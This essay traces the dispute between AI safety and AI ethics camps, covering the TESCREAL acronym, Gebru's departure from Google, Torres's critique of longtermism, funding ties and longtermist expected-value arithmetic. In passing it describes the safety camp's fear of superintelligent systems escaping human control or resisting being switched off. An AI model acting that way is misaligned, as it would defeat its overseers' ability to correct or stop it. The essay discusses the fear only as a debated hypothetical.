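# The TESCREAL critique and the difficulty of alliances between AI safety and AI ethics activists

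## AI safety and AI ethics before 2023

AI safety and AI ethics are research fields with associated political movements, and both try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. People in AI safety work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction, while people in AI ethics work mainly on harms AI already does, such as discrimination, labour exploitation, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few corporations. Both camps distrust the companies that build AI, and some people in each want those companies slowed or stopped, yet the two have found it hard to campaign together. Since 2023, some ethics critics have used the term TESCREAL to explain why. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym for seven ideologies (transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective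 altruism and longtermism) that they believe drive both the race to build powerful AI and much of the campaign to make it safe. The dispute and most of the grievances behind it date from before 2023.

### What each side fears

The AI safety movement worries most about kinds of AI that did not exist when the movement began. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means hypothetical AI that matches people across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, though critics ask whose goals those are. Safety researchers fear that people could no longer correct or switch off a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. They class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. The second half of that definition is contentious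 because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree bitterly about what humanity's "potential" is.

Ethics researchers start from systems already in use. Gebru became known for a paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate on women and people of colour, so anyone relying on it could end up discriminating against them. Others in the field study software that scores criminal defendants or sorts job applicants. Their objections to these systems don't depend on whether or when AGI will arrive.

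*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes and challenges the stereotypes of the two camps, but they are still the quickest way to introduce the disagreement. In these stereotypes, ethics people attribute AI's harms to social prejudice and inequality, which technology reflects and amplifies, while safety people attribute them to the technical difficulty of writing complicated human aims into code. Ethics researchers want developers to answer for what they build, and want help to go first to the people who now bear most of the harm. Safety researchers put much of their effort into technical alignment work, and some later argued for a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable systems for a fixed time, until conditions are met, or indefinitely.

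A factual disagreement underlies the difference in values. Safety people generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that escape human control. Ethics people think there is almost no chance of this in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues argue that this disagreement contributes to many of the others, including how far each side credits the other with good faith. That seems right, because someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy will naturally look for a motive when so many clever and well-funded people keep talking about it.

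The two camps also agree on more than their reputations suggest. Bristow and colleagues found that both want robust regulation, support many of the same policy proposals, and think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously. The camps' labels are also misleading, because using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. "Ethics" is an odd name for only one side when the other side's leading ideas come from moral philosophers.

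### How they came apart

The division began inside computer science. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to early researchers such as Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" among self-improving machines. These researchers expected machines to think at a human level soon. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow tools for single tasks, partly because talk of human-level AI had come to harm scientists' reputations. In the 2010s, deep learning began to produce impressive results. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a sober book about an idea that had sounded like science fiction, and celebrities took up the warning.

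In 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that the hand-wringing over superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including racism and sexism built into machine-learning systems. This was an early form of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money and political will away from current harms.

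Some AI researchers shared Crawford's skepticism about worrying over advanced AI, but their objections did not depend on any view about racism or inequality. Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Baum argued that the "presentist" camp, as he called it, contained two different groups: engineers who thought society's problems were not their responsibility, and critics like Crawford who focused almost entirely on them. He also saw an irony in "futurists" passing over racial bias in criminal sentencing to work on the far future, because they start from the principle that all lives count equally, whenever people live them, and the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias.

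### Who paid for what

AI safety developed around a few institutes and rich donors. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 Current Affairs essay by Torres, names several of them. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the institute large sums. Tallinn helped to start two more institutes: the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

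Effective altruism (EA), the wider movement behind the institutes, tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its usual starting point is an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in the early 1970s. Almost anyone would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child, and a dying child on another continent matters just as much, so people in rich countries ought to give away a good part of what they spend on themselves. In the 2000s, Oxford philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord asked where donations do the most good, and concluded that malaria nets and deworming do more than disaster relief. They also recommended "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job, even at an objectionable firm, and donating much of the salary. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (Robinson, 2023), an interview with Torres, both speakers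 complain that effective altruists hardly ever ask how colonialism or capitalism made poor countries poor. This complaint reflects much of the cultural gap between AI safety and AI ethics, since AI ethics researchers mostly study who holds power.

Longtermism grew out of EA. It holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. On this view, extinction is far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors, and a donor who began by funding malaria nets can end up funding research on superintelligence. Rationalism, a neighbouring community, supplied many of the arguments about AI. According to Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it to help people make better decisions and reach true beliefs.

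The ethics side had no comparable funder. Its researchers came from work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. Some worked at independent institutes such as AI Now, and many of the best known worked for the companies whose products they criticised, because those companies had the money. That arrangement broke down publicly in December 2020. Several academics had already tried to mend the split between AI safety and AI ethics by then.

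### Proposals for a bridge, 2018 to 2020

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. This would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. He suggested that societalists could work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about social consequences, and to press for policy general enough to outlast any one generation of technology. They could also do technical research that matters at every level of capability, such as work on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. Baum expected near-term issues to take priority in practice, since researchers and politicians already cared about them.

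In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnect between the two camps a mistake and gave each a reason to read the other's work. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now on privacy or bias could shape what happens when AI is far more capable, so they matter to long-term researchers. Researchers on present harms could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

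The most careful of the three proposals is Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects on society or distant ones;
- whether to prefer problems that are well understood or accept speculative ones;
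- whether to concentrate on the most extreme harms.

Each question is a matter of degree, and the answer to one does not settle the others. If today's algorithms entrench injustice for generations, for example, current technology has distant effects. Dividing the field into two camps leaves this problem out, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected it for that reason. They also showed how the division creates false disputes. Etzioni had argued against Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his argument never depended on its coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem in advance. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say what they mean by the two terms, to state the assumptions behind their projects, and to find out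 why others choose differently.

None of this reached beyond universities, partly because the proposals were written for researchers. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's piece was a two-page invited contribution to a specialist journal. Prunkl and Whittlestone addressed a conference, and suggested that conferences, workshops and journals host more debate. Nobody drafted a demand that a trade union or a civil rights group could sign. The proposals also came largely from one side, since three of the five authors worked at institutes devoted to catastrophic risk or the far future. Stix and Maas came nearest to politics in a follow-up, *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without reconciling their reasons for it. A coalition needs roughly that kind of agreement, but theirs was still a proposal in a journal.

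All these papers treated the split mainly as one of priorities and misunderstanding, which clearer language might ease. It was harder to see at the time that complaints about money, power and motive would harden the split over the next two years.

### Gebru's exit from Google

On 2 December 2020, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. She co-led the company's ethical AI team and had co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. The conflict was over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", a paper she had written with Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and four others. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, reported that Google had asked her to withdraw the paper.

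Google and Timnit Gebru disagreed about how she left the company. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard for publication, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. In a Twitter post reproduced by Information Age, Gebru wrote that she had not resigned but had asked for some conditions and promised to reply after her holiday. Google cut off her email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

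"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a program that strings together likely words without understanding them. The draft that MIT Technology Review read describes four dangers of building ever larger programs of this kind. The first is their energy use. The draft cites an estimate that training a single model by one especially energy-intensive method would emit about as much carbon dioxide as five average American cars do in their lifetimes, and it adds that rich organisations get most of the benefit while marginalised communities suffer most from climate change. The second is that companies collect so much data from the internet that nobody can check it for racist or sexist material. The third is that work on ever bigger models draws researchers away from systems that might achieve real understanding or manage with smaller, better-chosen data. The fourth is that fluent text fools people.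 As an example of machine translation going wrong, the draft describes the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic in 2017. Facebook translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested him.

None of the four points is about extinction or AGI. The point about misdirected effort resembles the distraction argument, but its target is the commercial race for scale, and many safety researchers could have agreed with it in 2020.

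Dean objected that the paper omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had been given only a day to review it. The draft nonetheless cites 128 works, according to MIT Technology Review, and Bender said that one or two authors could not have produced it alone. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. In 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and at least two engineers quit in protest, according to MultiLingual's *Timnit Gebru and The Problem with Large Language Models*.

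No published account gives AI safety campaigners any part in Gebru's departure, but it still soured relations between the two sides. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on a field whose leading experts depended on technology companies for their jobs. Bristow and colleagues report that the ethics side resents companies for punishing people who raised present-day harms, and that often the same companies now spend heavily on the safety movement's concerns, or at least claim to care about them. To an ethics researcher who had watched Gebru leave, a company's enthusiasm for preventing an AI catastrophe could look like an easy substitute for listening to its own staff.

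### Torres changes sides

Torres, by contrast, is a former member of the community they now attack. In a 2023 Truthout podcast with Kelly Hayes, they described discovering transhumanism in about 2005 through a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance human beings radically, perhaps until they are no longer human. Torres was horrified at first, because the people promoting these technologies admitted that the technologies might kill everyone, and thought it would be safer never to build them. Torres then decided that nobody could stop technology and that the best anyone could do was to join in and steer it, and became enthusiastic. They had grown up in a religious community full of talk about the end times, lost their faith at about 20, and found that transhumanism filled the gap.

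Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* records that Torres went on to work as a research assistant to Kurzweil and to write for the Future of Life Institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also hosted them for some months as a visiting scholar. In 2017 they published a book defending the general idea of longtermism, but they gradually broke with it around 2018 or 2019. Torres gave Hayes two reasons. They had begun to read authors who were not white men, and came to see the transhumanist utopia as impoverished, with no room for Indigenous, Muslim, feminist or disabled people's ideas of a good future. They had also studied utopian movements that turned violent, and found that many combined a vision of paradise with the belief that ends can justify means, as longtermism seemed to them to do.

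Torres put that case at length in a Current Affairs essay of July 2021, much of which works through longtermists' own arithmetic. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had supposed that 100 trillion people might live in the future. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would then save a million lives on average. On this reckoning, Torres wrote, a button that saves a million living people would be worth the same as one that reduces the risk of extinction by that tiny amount. Similar calculations count against spending on climate change, unless it might wipe out humanity, and in favour of spending on the risks of superintelligence. Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines.

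Torres also quoted the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who wrote in a 2013 dissertation that it seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Torres argued that this supports what the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy. Beckstead's claim was very likely to alienate AI ethics activists, who focus on whom technology harms. Torres objected, too, that the future longtermists want to protect includes replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, based on Torres's reading of Bostrom. Torres later used the term "pro-extinctionism" for views that accept or welcome the replacement of biological humans by posthumans or machines.

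In October 2021, Torres published a second essay, *Against longtermism*, in the magazine Aeon and called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

Longtermists answered on EA's forum. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but left out the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians. This accusation is fair. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to a short book by Torres, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer versions of longtermism by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill escape them. This defence is more convincing for Ord than for Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote that in judging an action one can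 often ignore its effects over the first hundred years or more, with short-run effects serving as "little more than tie-breakers". Neither reply refutes Torres's criticism of the Beckstead passage, which Torres quoted in full. The prediction of violence is less well supported. Torres told Hayes that in 2021 the worry was "merely hypothetical", and that they had not accused any actual longtermist of defending atrocities.

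Torres also wrote in the essay that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a short critique, and that several dozen people had sent Torres accounts of intimidation or similar treatment. By then Torres, like Gebru, believed that a powerful institution had punished dissent, and for both of them the dispute about AI had become one about the people involved.

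### The money in 2022, and the Wired article

Torres told Robinson that effective altruism had $46.1 billion in committed funding before November 2022, and that its leaders had spent £15 million on a country estate near Oxford. The total covers every cause the movement supports, including malaria nets, so it gives little indication of how much went to AI safety. The money had also reached electoral politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) describes the congressional candidate Carrick Flynn, who ran in an Oregon primary on economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. Expensive television advertising and talk of cryptocurrency money made voters suspect that outside interests were behind him, and he lost.

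The best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up earning to give, worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and then made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the spring of 2022 he led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded the year before with safety as its declared purpose. FTX supplied about $500 million of it. People in the safety movement could see the investment as a way to put careful people at the front of a race that would happen regardless, while critics could see it as adding another competitor, with money that a philosophy of doing good had helped to raise. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and part of the $46.1 billion disappeared with it.

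In the same month, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, which argued that effective altruism had shaped the agenda of AI research and so helped to create a race to build harmful systems. This went well beyond Crawford's view in 2016 that people worried about superintelligence were wasting everyone's time. An ethics campaigner who believes, as Gebru argued, that those people are helping to cause the harm has little reason to campaign alongside them.

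The Anthropic investment is good evidence that EA money went into building advanced AI as well as studying its dangers. It doesn't show that the movement started the race to build it or kept that race going. Google owned DeepMind, one of the first companies to aim openly at AGI, and by Torres's own figures Microsoft had put about $11 billion into OpenAI by 2023, more than twenty times what FTX put into Anthropic. Torres accepted that the hope of huge profits explained part of those companies' interest in AGI, but didn't think it was the full explanation. Gebru looked to eugenics for the rest. At an event that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement", and that she had approached Torres about writing a paper.

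## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

While working on the paper that Gebru had proposed, she and Torres had to list all the movements a person belonged to whenever they introduced someone new into the history of AGI. Torres describes Bostrom, for example, as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a technological singularity and helped to found longtermism. Bostrom is also a close colleague of the cosmist Ben Goertzel, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru told Truthdig's audience in 2023 that so many preliminaries made it "kind of impossible to get to the point". Torres therefore formed the acronym TESCREAL from the first letters of the seven movements, in roughly the order in which they had appeared.

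Gebru and Torres began using the word "TESCREAL" in public in March 2023. Torres reported in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or investigated it by June. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while. First Monday, an online journal about the internet, published the paper in April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Until then people argued about the idea from tweets, talks and magazine articles, and much of the published criticism answers Torres's journalism rather than the paper.

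Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper for general readers, describes the seven roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: the radical enhancement of human beings through technology.
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988 around the Extropy Institute, which hoped for limitless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan.
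- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will soon bring about a "singularity", after which change becomes too fast to comprehend.
- Cosmism: in the modern version that Goertzel set out in 2010, humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, founded in 2009, which regards AI as one of the world's most important problems.
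- Effective altruism: doing the most good, by explicit calculation.
- Longtermism: giving priority to the far future.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it. The June 2023 article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later uses a much broader definition that includes anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A LessWrong reader who donates to malaria charities meets the broader definition, but may think that colonising the galaxy is silly. Many of the later complaints about unfair lumping come from people who meet only the broader definition.

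Gebru and Torres make several claims in the paper, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest. They argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, that the same people and donors are involved in all of them, that those who fear AGI and those who want it quickly share one vision of the future, and that nobody can properly test a system like AGI for safety.

### Descent from eugenics

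Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop everyone else from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany modelled its programme on California's. Torres calls this the first wave, in which governments tried to shift the traits of a population over many generations. A second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Its supporters talk about individuals and parents choosing enhancements for themselves, and philosophers often call this "liberal eugenics".

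Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The reasoning went that if breeding or technology can produce the best possible human beings, there is no reason to stop at human beings. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that she had expected the connection between eugenics and AGI to be subtle and roundabout, and was surprised by how direct it was. She found it in Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted what he called "transhuman AGI".

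Gebru and Torres also make the stronger claim that many of the old eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including racism, classism and ableism, remain today. Their most damaging evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, in which he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and used a racial slur. After Torres found it, Bostrom apologised for the slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. He then complained on his website about "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what mattered. Other leading figures on the list also ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried in 1996 that the press would call them neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis.

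More recent evidence comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system for members of the movement that took points off anyone with an IQ below 120 and anyone working on global poverty or climate change. Torres adds that Bostrom listed, among existential risks, the possibility that less intellectually able people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". That example is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom said in the same passage that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic evolution is too slow for the effect to matter.

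Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is well supported, and Torres is right that the term "liberal eugenics" is in ordinary academic use. The link is weaker for the movements later in the acronym. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the Rationalist and effective altruist part of the bundle "does not have to be transhumanist", and that the whole bundle shares a wish to maximise something. *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry by Torres, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism. Effective altruism's founding argument, about a drowning child, has nothing to do with heredity, although Torres points out that Peter Singer, who devised it, also co-wrote a book endorsing infanticide for some disabled babies.

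The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about surviving attitudes, and the evidence for that claim consists of examples. These are worse than the usual embarrassing quotations because they concern some of the movement's most influential people, and they would give a Black or disabled activist good reason to be wary. But they can't show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who work on AI safety.

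### When a belief's origin matters

Even if the whole family tree is correct, it isn't obvious what follows, because people can reach a true belief by a disreputable route. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody concludes from this that wildlife conservation is eugenics. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origins the genetic fallacy. It is a mistake when the person who holds the belief has given reasons that anyone can check, as in a mathematical proof.

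Many beliefs about AI rest on trust in other people's judgement. When Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at 1 in 10, he was giving a judgement based on years of thought, and no outsider can redo the calculation. Anyone who adopts the figure is trusting Ord and the people he learned from. It is therefore reasonable to ask who these people are, who pays them, what they would like to be true and how they treat members of their community who disagree. The history in the TESCREAL paper is relevant to these questions. A community that recruits from a narrow group, relies on the same few donors and looks down on people with ordinary IQ scores may well convince itself of claims without good evidence.

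Even then, a claim isn't false just because its source is unreliable. If a thermometer has been stuck at 30 degrees all week, you can't use it to find out how warm it is, but you also can't conclude that it is cold. Bostrom's email gives people a reason to distrust his opinions about which human traits are worth having, but it has much less bearing on whether a capable machine would let its operators switch it off.

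Torres adds a psychological explanation to the historical one, saying that "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" missed the meaning and hope that religion gives and invented their own religion with AGI as its god. Torres speaks from experience, as a former believer in both Christianity and transhumanism. This explanation would undermine the fear of AI if it covered everyone who has the fear and if the fear had no other support. But it doesn't cover everyone. Gebru said in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, had become alarmed about extinction although neither had belonged to the bundle. She attributed their alarm to contact with people who did belong. Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. She may be right, but Hinton and Bengio may also have listened to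 the argument and found it convincing. The only way to tell is to assess the argument itself.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism to early and mid-twentieth-century theological disputes about determinism and the Second Coming. One could add that a person who has left two belief systems might be quick to see religion in a third. Neither observation shows that Gebru and Torres are wrong, for the same reasons that transhumanism's link to Huxley doesn't show that transhumanists are wrong.

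### The same people and the same money

The funding history is better supported, since most of it is on the public record. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demis Hassabis approached Thiel for money after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel, Musk and Tallinn became early investors in DeepMind. OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges totaling $1 billion from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others, and Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, most of it from Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX.

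The personal ties are just as close. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company" in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

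People who fit the label therefore played a large part in starting three of the companies that now lead the AI race. This is the strongest evidence for the TESCREAL argument, and it counts against the view that the safety movement is purely an outside critic of the industry. But such ties are easy to exaggerate. Globaia's list of funding includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's company, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

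Shared donors are also weak evidence of what any particular person believes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked on a podcast in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, argued in Asterisk that Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the others, when many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Many people who work in AI have never heard of any of the seven.

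Torres has a reasonable answer to part of this, which is that the claim concerns the people who set and fund the field's goals. In the 2023 article, Torres accepted that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views but added that the most influential figures often do. Torres also compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, in which towns have merged until nobody can find the boundaries. That comparison describes the Extropian mailing list in 1996 fairly well, but it fits effective altruism less well, because some people joined that movement to pay for mosquito nets.

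The harder problem is showing that these ideologies caused the pursuit of AGI. The researchers who launched the field of AI in 1955 already hoped for machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking, more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed. Torres grants that Google and Microsoft want profit but calls ideology a "no less integral" part of the picture. This is plausible for the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, when AGI looked like a poor investment. But the hope of making money seems enough to explain what companies have spent since ChatGPT.

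### One vision and two camps

People who expect AI to kill everyone have become known as "doomers", and people who want it built as fast as possible call themselves "accelerationists". Torres argued in 2023 that the two camps imagine the same future, with digital minds, immortality and settlements throughout space, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In 2026 Torres described the difference as one of timing, with many effective altruists thinking society isn't ready for superintelligence yet and the accelerationists thinking it is. Torres has also written of effective altruism and effective accelerationism, a movement that began largely to mock it, that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". The line appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

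Brennan concedes much of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equality before the law. Brennan thinks the word TESCREAL can help confused outsiders in the same way. But the comparison has a limit that matters for politics, because nobody deciding how to vote would treat the two parties as interchangeable on the basis of those shared beliefs.

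By 2026 Brennan doubted that Andreessen and AI safety advocates even shared the same assumptions. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to dismantle the asteroid belt and build a home there for immortal superbeings. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan said. This does look like more than a difference about odds, because people who disagree about how powerful AI will be are picturing different futures.

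Effective accelerationists and Yudkowsky also disagree about who gets to live in the future. On an early website, the accelerationists declared that they had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", while Brennan describes Yudkowsky as "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Torres calls both positions pro-extinctionist because *Homo sapiens* eventually gives way to something else in each. Whether that is fair depends on whether a digital copy with your memories, preferences and personality is you. If it is, uploading everyone who wants it keeps people alive; otherwise, it replaces them. Brennan thinks the copy is you and Torres thinks it is somebody else, but Brennan objects mainly to the "vitriol and condescension" with which Torres holds that view. The label "pro-extinctionist" also doesn't distinguish people who choose to change themselves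 from people whom a machine kills. Most people would think that distinction matters a great deal, including many who would never upload themselves.

### The longtermist arithmetic

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation assumes 100 trillion future people, but Bostrom's estimate leads to a much more extreme result. He has suggested the accessible universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ people (a 1 followed by 58 zeros), most of them digital minds living in simulations.

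Suppose a project lowers the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰, about the chance of winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery five times in a row. With 10⁵⁸ future lives at stake, the project still saves 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives on average, or a billion billion. Torres compares the future population with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty today. Even if the same money could save all of them from certain death, the tiny cut in risk would save about 770 million times as many lives on average.

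Bostrom published a similar calculation with a smaller population. He gave a 1% chance to a future of 10⁵² lives, and wrote that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The inputs as Torres reports them give 10³⁰ lives, far more than Bostrom claimed.

The multiplication is correct, so anyone who rejects the answer has to reject a premise. One premise is that creating a happy person counts for as much as saving an existing person's life. Torres says they left longtermism partly because they studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with this question, and found the arguments weaker than they had thought. Another premise is that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit is worth the product of the two. This leads to puzzles that philosophers call "Pascal's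 mugging", after an unarmed mugger who promises you a fantastic reward tomorrow for your wallet today. The calculation also assumes that the donor knows whether the project raises or lowers the risk. Nobody could detect a change of one part in 10⁴⁰, let alone tell its direction, and I'd guess that this practical objection would stop most people before the philosophical ones did.

Brennan replies that hardly anyone reasons this way in practice. Longtermist philosophers treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve, and Nick Beckstead, whose remark about saving lives in rich countries Torres had attacked, co-wrote a paper on it. Rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument because its conclusion is monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of when to stop. Large donors also divide their money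 between present and future people. All this makes the movement less alarming, but it also means that its members rely on instinct to hold back from some of their own arguments.

### Fear of extinction without longtermism

Longtermism isn't needed to worry about extinction. About 8 billion people are alive. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone yet to be born. Where the two ways of counting come apart is at very low probabilities:

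| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss if 10⁵⁸ future people count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10⁵⁷ |
| 1% | 80 million | 10⁵⁶ |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10⁵² |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10⁴⁹ |

Someone who cares only about the living should be very worried by a 1% chance of AI catastrophe. If the chance is one in a million, they should probably put malaria first, since it kills hundreds of thousands of people every year. At the odds in the bottom row, only a longtermist still has reason to panic. As Brennan points out, nobody has rebuilt their life around AI while believing that the odds were one in a billion. People in the safety movement generally expect very powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. They therefore disagree with the ethics side mostly over a factual question, the odds in the left-hand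 column.

Brennan concludes that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes a little too far, because the philosophy affects what people would sacrifice. A war that killed 4 billion people and removed a 1% risk of extinction would be an atrocity if only the living counted, since it would kill fifty times as many people as it could be expected to save. If 10⁵⁸ future people counted too, the war would be easily justified. Yudkowsky, asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, replied that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He thinks that AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone, so he could have defended drastic measures for the sake of the living alone. Torres is entitled to find it frightening that he appealed to humanity's future in space instead.

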